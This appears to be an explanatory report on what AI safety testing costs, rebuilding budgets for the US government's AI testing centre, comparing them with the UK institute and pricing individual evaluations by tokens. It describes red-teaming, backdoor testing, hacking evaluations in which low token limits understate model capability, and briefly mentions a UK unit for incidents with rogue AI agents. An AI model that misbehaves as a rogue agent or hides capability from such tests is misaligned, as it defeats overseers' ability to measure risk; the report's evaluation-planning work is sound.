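# How much AI safety work costs, and why estimates differ by method

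## What is being costed and the main ways to cost it

For budgeting purposes, AI safety work is the testing and supervision that people carry out to learn whether an AI system could cause serious harm, and to prevent that harm. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do much of it, and government institutes, universities and specialist firms do the rest. The government institutes date from 2023, and nobody has settled what the work should cost. Figures for the US government's testing centre alone run from $26 million to $850 million a year, and both come from one document by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Some of the spread in such figures reflects real disagreement, for instance about what a good engineer earns. Much of it arises because people are answering different questions, even though they all give their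 answers in dollars.

### Evaluation, red-teaming and oversight

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and it has no standard price because the term covers many kinds of work. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the British government institute's first year of testing, includes question sets that another AI model grades, tasks in which the model operates a computer on its own, sessions in which experts probe it by hand, and "human uplift" studies, which measure whether people do better at a task with the model than with ordinary tools such as internet search. The institute planned to spend a few days on its lightest, automated tier of tests (one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results), one to two weeks on a tier with some manual work, and several weeks on the deepest. It described these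 tiers as an ideal it was still working towards.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Humans can do it by hand, software can generate the attacks, or the two can take turns. OpenAI has used all three approaches, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Red-teaming overlaps with evaluation. UK AISI, for example, counts expert red-teaming as one of its evaluation techniques, so a budget with a separate line for each can easily count the same hours twice.

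Oversight means the standing arrangements for people inside or outside a developer to check that it follows its own safety rules. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives several examples in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve developers' policies. Anthropic's policy at the time provided for an officer responsible for carrying it out, a channel for anonymous reports of non-compliance, and a roughly yearly review by an outside party. Oversight also includes human supervision of an AI system at work, which costs more as people use the system more.

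All this work draws on much the same inputs. The safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers who sign it to give their testing teams these inputs: model access, information, computing power, engineering support, adequate staffing and time. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

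The first cost is specialist staff. Under the Code, a tester might qualify by having a doctorate or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, having designed a widely used evaluation method, or having worked in the field for three years. People with these credentials have other job offers, and IFP expects that a government centre would need to pay its senior researchers more than the usual federal salary ceiling.

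Testers need computing power, or compute, for long test runs, parallel runs and repeats. Part of this is test-time compute, which is the compute a model is allowed to use while it attempts a task. A tester who limits test-time compute to save money may conclude that a model cannot do something that a better-funded user would soon get it to do.

Outside experts supply knowledge that the testing team lacks, and the mix of expertise changes with the product. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI prioritized fields such as natural science and cybersecurity for the language model GPT-4, but focused more on misinformation and bias in pictures for the image generator DALL-E 3.

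Testers need secure facilities because they handle unreleased models and because their findings can amount to instructions for misuse. UK AISI described regular penetration tests of its own systems, code names for companies and exercises, and limits on each staff group's access to only what it needed. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal for a larger US testing centre, goes further by including dedicated high-security computing facilities.

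Time before release is the easiest input to leave out of a budget. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or re-run failed ones. A longer window takes more expert hours, ties up the developer's own staff and may delay the release, and the cost of a delay doesn't appear on any invoice. UK AISI reduced the time pressure by designing its tests and drafting the form of its report before it received the model, though those hours still have to be paid for.

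### Adequacy standards

Nobody can say how much AI safety work is enough until someone states an adequacy standard, meaning the level of safety evidence or protection that a budget should buy.

Current rules mostly set the standard with adjectives instead of measurable terms. In the passages METR collected, the EU Code of Practice allows a developer to proceed only if the risks are "acceptable", and OpenAI's policy calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Code's resource clauses call for "adequate" compute and "adequate" staffing. Nobody can write a budget from those words alone. The Code also obliges each developer to define measurable tiers of risk, so a developer's own framework may contain a usable standard, though two developers need not choose the same one. The Code does describe one kind of attacker in enough detail that an engineer could cost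 a defence: a non-state group roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, working for several months with up to €1 million.

One kind of standard counts the work as enough when a team has finished a list of tasks assigned by somebody with authority. IFP took this approach with the duties that the US government's AI Action Plan gives to its testing centre. Completion is easy to check, but a team can finish every task and still miss a dangerous model if the list omits the test that would have caught it.

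A stricter standard requires enough trials to support, at a stated level of confidence, a numerical claim such as "the model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts". Much existing work was never designed to meet this standard. UK AISI noted that expert red-teamers usually try each scenario once, which can reveal a failure but cannot show that failures are rare. Such a claim also becomes outdated. OpenAI's policy treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later achieve, because the tools around models keep improving.

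Economists tend to favour a third standard, which is to reduce the risk until further spending would cost more than the harm it prevents. This requires a money value for the harm and some idea of how much spending reduces the risk, neither of which the task list requires. Unlike the task list, this standard can show that a given budget is too large.

Work that meets one of these standards may not meet another. A centre could complete its tasks but run too few trials to support any estimate of the failure rate, and a developer could demonstrate a very low failure rate for a harm too minor to justify the expense.

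### Four methods of estimating

The method of estimating usually follows from the standard. An **itemised estimate** suits the task list. The estimator breaks the work into tasks, assigns staff, compute and purchases to each, and adds up:

*cost = sum over all tasks of (staff × cost per person + compute + purchases)*

Staff numbers here are normally in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full working year, so two half-time testers make one. The result is an estimate of what it would cost to do these things. *Cost Estimating Methods*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, calls this approach engineering build-up, or bottom-up estimating. Its great advantage is that readers can see exactly what the total includes. According to GAO, its drawbacks are that small errors can grow as they add up, estimators can accidentally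 leave out an element, and the method needs a well-known and stable specification. The need for a stable specification is a serious problem in AI testing, where the specification changes with the models.

Itemised totals can also look more solid than they are, because the items themselves may be estimated from comparisons and multipliers. In one of GAO's examples, an estimator calculates 3,552 hours of labour for a sheet-metal part on a new aircraft by taking 2,000 hours from a similar part on the F/A-18 fighter, then multiplying by 1.2 for past variance and by 1.48 for support labour. Parts of AI safety budgets are estimated in a similar way. IFP sets the testing centre's compute budget at 8 percent of its staff and overhead costs, without listing the runs that would use it.

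A **ratio estimate** starts from the top. The estimator takes a share of some total, or scales the spending of a comparable organisation:

*cost = share × total budget, or cost = peer's cost × (own size ÷ peer's size)*

Costing by analogy estimates what we would spend if we spent in the same proportion as a comparable organisation. It is quick and needs little data, which makes it attractive early on, but the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison. GAO gives the example of a jet engine with 12,000 pounds of thrust that costs $5.2 million. If cost rises in proportion to thrust, a 16,000-pound engine should cost $6.9 million, but GAO asks for a compelling engineering reason to assume that it does. For a testing centre, it is far from obvious which measure should replace thrust. The UK institute has almost six times the funding of its US counterpart and more than three times the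 staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. An American planner who matched the British headcount would roughly triple the size of the US centre, while one who matched the British funding would make it nearly six times as large.

An optimistic comparison with past projects can make an estimate too low. GAO reports that in 2004 a US military satellite office estimated that a new system would cost about $6 billion, assuming it would have ten times its predecessor's capacity at half the cost and weight. An independent team looked at the weights of past satellites, judged the assumption unachievable, and estimated the cost at $8.7 billion.

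Both methods price something whose size another person has already fixed. An **evidence-based estimate** works out the size too, from the claim that the developer wants to make:

*cost = cost of building the test + (number of trials the claim needs × cost per trial)*

This method estimates the cost of gathering enough evidence to support a specific safety claim. A statistical calculation gives the number of trials needed, which rises steeply as the claimed failure rate falls. The cost per trial still has to come from an itemised estimate or a past invoice. The result applies only to that claim, so a budget for supporting a claim about biological weapons pays for no evidence about cyberattacks.

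An **optimal-spending estimate** looks for the point at which one more dollar spent on safety buys exactly one dollar's worth of reduced risk:

*spend until (fall in the probability of harm per extra dollar) × (dollar value of the harm) = 1*

This method estimates how much to spend on safety, but its inputs are difficult to set. The formula assumes that each further dollar reduces risk by less than the one before, so if the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, the right budget is zero. The result also depends on whose losses are counted, because a developer that counts only its own will stop spending well before a government that counts everyone's. The formula gives a total budget but doesn't show what to spend it on.

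Observed spending is what an organisation reports that it spends now, and it is separate from these four. FedScoop reported that Congress appropriated $10 million for the US centre in fiscal 2026, while the congressman whose bill would write the centre into law thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year. Observed spending is still useful because salaries and invoices supply the unit costs for an itemised estimate, and peers' budgets supply the base for a ratio. But if a peer spends too little, a ratio based on its budget will produce an estimate that is too low.

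### Accounting choices that change the total

Two people can agree on the standard, the method and every fact and still publish very different totals. Suppose a developer employs ten testers, each on an annual salary of $150,000. The loaded cost of a tester is that salary plus benefits, premises and the other costs of employing a person. IFP estimates loaded cost by multiplying salary by about 1.8, a figure it benchmarked to the accounts of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US centre's parent agency. At 1.8, each tester costs $270,000 a year. The multiplier may be too high for a small firm in rented offices, because the institute runs laboratories.

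Suppose also that the developer tests three models a year, would have employed six of the ten people anyway, and must build a secure test room for $900,000. Everything in the table is invented except the multiplier.

| Way of counting the same team | Arithmetic | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Salary only | 10 × $150,000 | $1.5 million a year |
| Loaded cost | 10 × $270,000 | $2.7 million a year |
| Loaded cost, first year, with the room | $2.7 million + $0.9 million | $3.6 million |
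| Loaded cost, added staff only | 4 × $270,000 | $1.08 million a year |
| Loaded cost per model | $2.7 million ÷ 3 | $0.9 million per model |
| Salary per model, added staff only | 4 × $150,000 ÷ 3 | $0.2 million per model |

The highest figure is 18 times the lowest, and nobody has hired or dismissed a single tester in between.

The rows that count only four people show the incremental cost, which is the cost of a requirement beyond what the organisation would have done anyway. A legislator needs this figure to judge the burden of a new rule, while someone founding a testing team from nothing needs the full cost. Estimating incremental cost means guessing what organisations would do without the rule, which is difficult in this field. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies often arrange outside assessments that no law requires, so an estimator has to decide whether they would have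 kept doing so.

Estimates need to separate one-off costs from recurring ones. The Federation of American Scientists puts the set-up cost of its proposed centre well above a year's running costs. The same work can count as either kind of cost, depending on how often it needs updating. IFP treats building tests as work for the early years, because it thinks a finished suite can run for many years before it needs major updates. But UK AISI reported that it routinely revises its approach. If such revision is normal, much of the supposedly one-off cost recurs every year.

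Converting between cost per model and cost per organisation requires an agreed count of models. Under the Code of Practice, a single "model" may include many versions with different tools or safeguards, and a developer can skip outside evaluation for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Multiplying the cost per model by the number of product launches could therefore give a total that is too high or too low. Some of the policies in METR's comparison also call for new assessments every three or six months, whether or not the developer has launched anything.

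The last choice is whose costs to count. The Code makes developers responsible for giving outside evaluators access, time and other resources, but it also defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the developer. The parties have to work out a form of payment that satisfies both conditions. When a government institute does the testing, taxpayers cover its staff, but the developer still spends engineers' time on access and security. An estimate for society as a whole has to include both sides' costs and count any fee between them only once.

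## A budget for the US government's AI testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By late 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

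The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a long list of jobs for the centre, but the plan has no legal force. IFP combined that list with the duties in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement of the centre, sorted them into four workstreams, and estimated the staff and money each would need. Its researchers talked to people at leading evaluation organisations and compared their staffing numbers with those of similar bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute.

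The budget covers two versions of the centre. The limited version, at $26 million a year, would run its core tests on new American and foreign models, checking for cyber vulnerabilities, hidden backdoors, Chinese state propaganda and help with weapons of mass destruction. It would also write baseline standards and meet with industry twice a year, but would lack the capacity to work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or to help AI companies protect their designs from theft. The full version, at $84 million a year, would do all of these tasks.

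IFP estimates that the centre has about $15 million available in fiscal 2026. Congress appropriated up to $10 million of this. The rest is half of a $10 million loan, which IFP spreads over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government computer systems. According to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, agencies usually have to repay the fund in full over five years. NIST had already begun repaying by November 2025, but it was unclear which account the money came from. IFP's estimate therefore overstates the centre's lasting income, which is at most $10 million a year, and less if the centre has to repay the loan itself.

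### Rebuilding the $84 million

IFP lists every cost in a linked spreadsheet, but its published text contains enough to rebuild most of the total.

The calculation starts with a salary of $195,200, the top step of the highest ordinary federal pay grade in Washington in 2025. Applying IFP's multiplier of 1.8 gives a loaded cost of $351,360, which IFP rounds to about $350,000. Dividing each workstream's cost by that figure gives the number of people it would pay for.

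| Workstream | Published cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor the field and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Distribute findings, work with industry and on international standards | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 148 |

The results of all four divisions are within 0.05 of a whole number, which would be unlikely if the workstream budgets covered anything besides staff. The $52 million therefore almost certainly pays for 148 people and nothing else.

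IFP then adds leadership, operations and other support staff, with one support worker for every six to ten technical staff. It adds 10 percent to the staff bill for other overheads. Finally, it sets contracts and grants at 10 percent of the resulting sum, and compute at 8 percent of the same sum. The table follows these steps at both ends of the support ratio, and its last column shows what it would take to reach $84 million.

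| Step ($ million, rounded) | One support worker per ten staff | One per six | Needed to reach $84 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstream staff | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Support staff | 5.2 | 8.7 | 12.7 |
| Other overheads (10%) | 5.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants (10%) | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Compute (8%) | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Total | 74.2 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

IFP's published steps fall $5 million to $10 million short of its $84 million total. To close the gap, the centre would need about 36 support staff, or one for every four people in the workstreams, which is outside IFP's stated range. Perhaps IFP applied the ratio more than once, since two separate support teams, each with one worker for every eight people, would bring the total to $84.4 million, but its text doesn't confirm this. It is also unclear whether $84 million is a minimum or a maximum, because the summary has "at least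 $84 million" and the appendix heading has "up to $84M".

The gap is small beside the other disagreements about this centre. The rebuilding is more useful for showing how few independent numbers the estimate contains. Every addition is a percentage of the staff bill, so the whole budget reduces to one line:

*annual cost = staff × $195,200 × 1.8 × 1.10 × 1.18 = staff × about $456,000*

At that rate, $84 million pays for about 184 people and $26 million for about 57. IFP doesn't divide the limited budget by workstream, so the figure of 57 is an inference from the formula.

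The headcount is the first thing to question in the total. IFP chose the staff numbers by judgement and deliberately set several of them low. It considers the detection of backdoors an open research problem that could absorb many more people, but keeps the team small because much of that research can happen outside government. It assigns few people to testing general capabilities, which industry already does well. It also expects other departments, such as Energy and Homeland Security, to help build the tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Taxpayers would also pay for those departments' staff, so finishing the list would cost them more than the centre's own budget.

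### A second budget for the same centre

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* contains an itemised budget for CAISI of $59.2 million a year, also built with the Action Plan's tasks in mind. It assumes a salary of $190,000 and adds 30 percent of salary for benefits and 50 percent for indirect costs, for a total of $342,000 per employee. That is within 3 percent of IFP's figure, even though IFP took its multiplier from NIST's accounts and *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* took its benefits rate from labour statistics.

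| | IFP, full version | *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | about 184 (implied) | 100 |
| Loaded cost per person | $351,000 | $342,000 |
| Staff and other overheads | $71.2 million | $34.2 million |
| Contracts and grants (the second budget also includes events and travel) | $7.1 million | $20.0 million |
| Compute | $5.7 million | $5.0 million |
| Total | $84.0 million | $59.2 million |

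The two budgets assume similar costs per person but different numbers of staff. IFP's budget divides staff by task, with 70 people building tests and standards. The smaller budget divides them largely by subject, with ten experts each for cybersecurity, biology and Chinese Communist Party influence in models, five for threats from foreign adversaries, and twenty general AI scientists. It also includes almost three times as much money for outside work as IFP's, so some of the difference in headcount may be work that one budget assigns to employees and the other to contractors.

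Mixing the two gives a rough idea of how far reasonable planners could differ while agreeing on pay. A staff of 100 at IFP's all-in rate would cost about $46 million. IFP's larger staff with a $20 million budget for outside work would cost about $97 million. The highest of these sums is about twice the lowest, even though the prices used are nearly identical.

### Testing the assumptions

IFP applies one salary to all staff, and acknowledges that this overstates administrators' pay and understates senior researchers' pay. These errors can largely cancel out. If the centre paid 30 senior researchers $300,000 each and 36 support staff $120,000 each (both salaries are invented), then under IFP's formula the researchers would cost $7.3 million more and the support staff $6.3 million less, raising the total by only about $1 million.

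The multipliers are a bigger worry than the flat salary. Because every other cost is a percentage of pay, a $100,000 rise for one researcher adds $234,000 to the budget, even though some costs, such as office space, don't depend on pay. The multipliers may also count some costs twice. The multiplier of 1.8 comes from the ratio of NIST's internal operating costs to its salaries, excluding research contracts and grants. Those operating costs presumably already include a lot of administration and overhead. If so, the extra 10 percent for "other overhead costs" counts some of the same costs again, and part of the line for support staff may too. Removing the 10 percent alone would lower the total to about $76 million.

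Compute is the weakest part of the estimate. It is set at 8 percent of the staff bill plus overheads, or $5.7 million, so it grows only when the centre hires people. But the compute a testing centre needs depends on how many models it tests, how often it repeats the tests and how long each model may work on a task, which have little to do with the size of the payroll. If longer test runs multiplied the compute bill by ten, the total would rise to about $135 million with no new staff. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* gives a similar compute figure of $5 million, but this is a round sum with no list of test runs behind it, so it does little to confirm IFP's figure.

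The UK's experience suggests that much of the compute a testing body uses may never appear in its budget. The UK AI Security Institute lists £66 million of funding per financial year and, separately, priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute in national research facilities. It shares those machines with other researchers, so the two sums can't simply be added together. Still, a US budget based only on the £66 million would leave out compute that the British testers rely on.

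The last assumption is that finished test suites will stay useful for many years. This doesn't lower the $84 million, which already pays all 70 people in the building workstream every year. It matters later, because IFP counts on some of those people moving to running the tests they built.

There are good reasons to expect a test suite to have a shorter useful life. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* reports that during the 180 days officials took to write the Action Plan, the best AI score on one reasoning benchmark rose from 41.7 to 62.4 percent, and the length of the software tasks that models could complete nearly tripled. A suite that separates strong models from weak ones in January may do so badly by July. Scoring methods can go out of date too. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in La Nación's copy of an Associated Press report (2026), gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight.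 Earlier tests checked only whether the agent had made the booking, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way. Checking every step takes longer and needs different tests.

If IFP were counting on half of the 70 builders to become test runners, but constant rebuilding kept them working as builders, the centre would have to hire 35 more people. At IFP's rate, that would cost about $16 million a year.

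### One peer, several answers

A planner could base the budget on what another government spends instead of on a list of tasks. The UK AI Security Institute is the obvious comparison, though Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing the most advanced models.

Official figures for the British institute's budget are fairly consistent. The institute's own figure is £66 million a year. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, a press release of October 2025, allocates it £240 million for the spending period that ends in 2029/30, an average of £60 million a year over the four years from 2026/27. In July 2026 the *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) put the number of advanced models it had tested at more than 30 and its technical staff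 at just over 100, excluding people who work on policy, strategy and operations.

If the US centre matched the British institute's budget, it would have close to IFP's figure. The Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), carried by ABC News, puts the US centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million. At $1.30 to the pound, the British budget of £66 million is $86 million. Transformer's ratio of almost six to one fits the same budget if the American figure is the $15 million that includes the loan.

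The itemised and ratio estimates are almost the same, but this doesn't independently confirm the $84 million. IFP compared its staffing with the British institute's while making its estimate and took its support ratios partly from there, which would tend to make the two budgets similar.

Matching the UK institute's share of government spending would give the US centre a far larger budget, which IFP calculates at $850 million a year. IFP doesn't show the working in its text, and the number is hard to reproduce. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* puts the centre's 2025 funding at 0.00014 percent of the federal budget, which implies a federal budget of about $7.1 trillion, and $850 million is about 0.012 percent of that. For the institute's £66 million to be the same share of British spending, the British total would have to be around £550 billion, but UK public spending is about £1.3 trillion a year.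 Using that total, the British share is about 0.005 percent, and the American equivalent is about $360 million.

IFP may have used a narrower British total, such as one that excludes welfare payments and debt interest. If so, a fair comparison would need an equally narrow American total, and the $850 million would shrink for that reason instead. Either way, the figure is too uncertain to quote without showing how it was calculated.

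Even with the arithmetic corrected, it isn't clear why the cost of testing should rise with the size of a government. Two governments that test the same model to the same depth need about the same number of hours, whatever their total budgets. IFP doesn't give the kind of engineering reason for scaling that GAO asks for. The share of government spending does show how highly each government ranks this work against its other spending. Using it also makes some sense if the goal is to reduce expected harm, because a larger economy has more to lose. But the comparison in dollars is more useful to a planner who wants to know what the work costs.

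A third way to estimate the budget is by spending per staff member. The British institute spends up to £660,000, or about $860,000, for each member of its technical staff. IFP's full version would spend about $570,000 for each of the 148 people in its four workstreams. At the British rate, they would cost up to $127 million. Some of the difference comes from outside research, since the institute says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants. Even so, IFP's all-in cost per person doesn't seem extravagant.

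A peer's budget also changes for reasons unrelated to the American centre's work. On 24 October 2026 the British government outlined an additional £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the Treasury spread that sum evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, the annual budget would reach about £100 million, or $130 million. An American planner who matched the British budget in dollars would then have to request about 50% more, even though the American centre's tasks had not changed. The increase also suggests that British ministers no longer thought the old budget was enough, which weakens the case for using it as a measure of adequacy.

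The UK institute and the US centre also have different jobs. The autumn Budget gave £165 million to a new biosecurity initiative separate from the institute. That initiative also gets up to £200 million in model access and credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British technology trade association techUK. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that a further £40 million will establish a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. In the US, IFP would have a single centre develop biological tests with other agencies, write standards, help set up a system for sharing reports of AI attacks, and advise intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects. The figure for UK spending therefore depends on which of these British bodies the planner counts.

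### What Washington has offered

The White House asked Congress for $27 million for the centre in fiscal 2027: an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of new models, tests of Chinese systems and assessments of AI progress. The request is very close to IFP's limited version and, on IFP's formula, would pay for about 59 people. IFP considers it too small, partly because officials prepared it before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, models that IFP describes as a marked advance in the ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help.

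In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriation. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes his explanation that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many critical technical experts the centre could hire, again because the right number wasn't clear. Staff make up most of the centre's cost, so its budget depends largely on how many people it hires.

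The administration could find some of the money without waiting for Congress. IFP points to NIST's main science account, which has about $1.1 billion a year, roughly 70 percent of it flexible. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of the flexible money away from other NIST laboratories.

In November 2026 the Associated Press still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year, enough for about 22 people on IFP's formula. The centre had hired a director in April and lost him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In October CNA, a Singapore news outlet, relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Some observers told the Associated Press that being closer to the president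 might bring more funding, while others feared that it would allow officials to soften or bury the centre's findings.

These changes affect the estimate as well as the politics. IFP assigns 29 people to distribute findings, shape international standards and coordinate with industry, at a cost of about $13 million a year once the percentages are added. A centre that reports privately to the White House needs fewer of them. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn, quoted in La Nación's copy of the report, asks what role government testing would play if AI companies hire outside evaluators. The answer affects the need for the 39 people who would monitor the field and run tests. If outside auditors did the routine testing well, the government might need closer to the 57 staff of the limited version, plus people qualified to check the auditors' work.

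## The price of running one evaluation

To estimate compute from the tests themselves, a planner needs to know what one evaluation costs. Neither of the compute figures for the US centre is based on that cost. Published costs range from 57 cents, for running a set of science questions on a cheap model in 2025, to roughly $20,000, for one model's single attempt at each of 68 unsolved mathematics problems in 2026.

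Both figures cover only running the model. Someone also has to build the tasks beforehand, then grade the answers and read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. Some evaluations also need experts, or a group of people who attempt the same tasks for comparison. Running costs get most of the attention because they are the easiest to look up. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of a word.

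### The running cost

The formula is a plain multiplication:

*running cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token*

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, maintains FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of 50 unsolved mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four attempts at each problem and may write up to one million tokens per attempt. A model that used its whole allowance would write 50 × 4 × 1 million = 200 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of $25 per million tokens, the run would cost $5,000.

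The actual cost could be lower because models often stop before the limit, or higher because developers charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. The charge for reading matters most for agents, models that work through many steps with tools such as a command line, because they usually have to re-read their earlier steps before taking the next one. Developers charge less for this re-reading, but Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that it still made up a significant part of the cost of running SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix. An accurate estimate has to calculate the cost of each kind of token separately.

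Ordinary agent tests are fairly cheap. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. Longer tasks cost more. One pass through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), while one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive model.

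The choice of model can change the price more than the choice of test. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) estimates the cost of three tests with three models at April 2025 prices. All three models are now old, so the table shows past costs rather than current ones.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|
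| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | $81.27 | $1.09 | $0.57 |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | $197.14 | $1.57 | $2.26 |
| GAIA Level 3 (hard tasks for a general assistant) | $1,265.02 | $9.37 | $15.11 |

On these figures, GAIA cost 135 times as much to run with GPT-4.5 as with DeepSeek-R1. (Abbas and colleagues write "over 80 times", but that ratio compares GPT-4.5 with Llama.) Of the two cheaper models, DeepSeek-R1 cost about twice as much as Llama on GPQA but less on the other two tests. A planner who knew which test to run but not which model to use could have misestimated the cost by a factor of a hundred.

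### Raising the token limit

The evaluator chooses how many tokens a model may use per attempt, and a low limit saves money by stopping the model sooner. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured what evaluations miss under such limits by testing six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with higher token limits than usual. Each model had ten attempts at each task. In five attempts, the software told the model whether each answer it submitted was correct, and in the other five it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the software ended the attempt if the model kept repeating itself.

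| Benchmark | Typical token limit | Limit tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

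Where the typical limit is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range. The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of the same research, reports a gain of about 25 percent on the two software benchmarks, much larger than the table shows, probably because it starts from one million tokens and the table starts from 7.3 or 16 million. If so, a tester who stops at one million tokens misses a substantial gain, but paying to go from 16 million to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro adds almost nothing.

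The hacking results matter more for safety. AISI had already run models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string, allowing up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. AISI also used The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a practice network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

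AISI then estimated each model's 80 percent time horizon for hacking, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has an 80 percent chance of completing. For the most capable models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend was also about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit. A government that relied on the cheaper runs would have underestimated both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

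The more informative runs, which allow more tokens per attempt, cost a lot more. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks use at most 0.89 billion tokens with a limit of 2.5 million per attempt, and at most 17.75 billion with a limit of 50 million. At an invented average price of $1 per million tokens, which assumes that most of the tokens are text the model re-reads at a discount, the maximum bill per model rises from about $890 to $17,750. Actual bills would be lower, because an attempt ends when the model succeeds.

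A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs generally rises with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. At $1 per million tokens, a single attempt at a week-long task would cost thousands of dollars. AISI has checked this relationship only for hacking and software tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

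Nobody has yet found the token budget at which hacking scores stop rising. All ten models that AISI tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports continued improvement up to 100 million tokens on four benchmarks, though each tenfold increase eventually raised scores by less than the one before. A tester therefore can't count on being able to afford enough tokens for the score to level off. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks.

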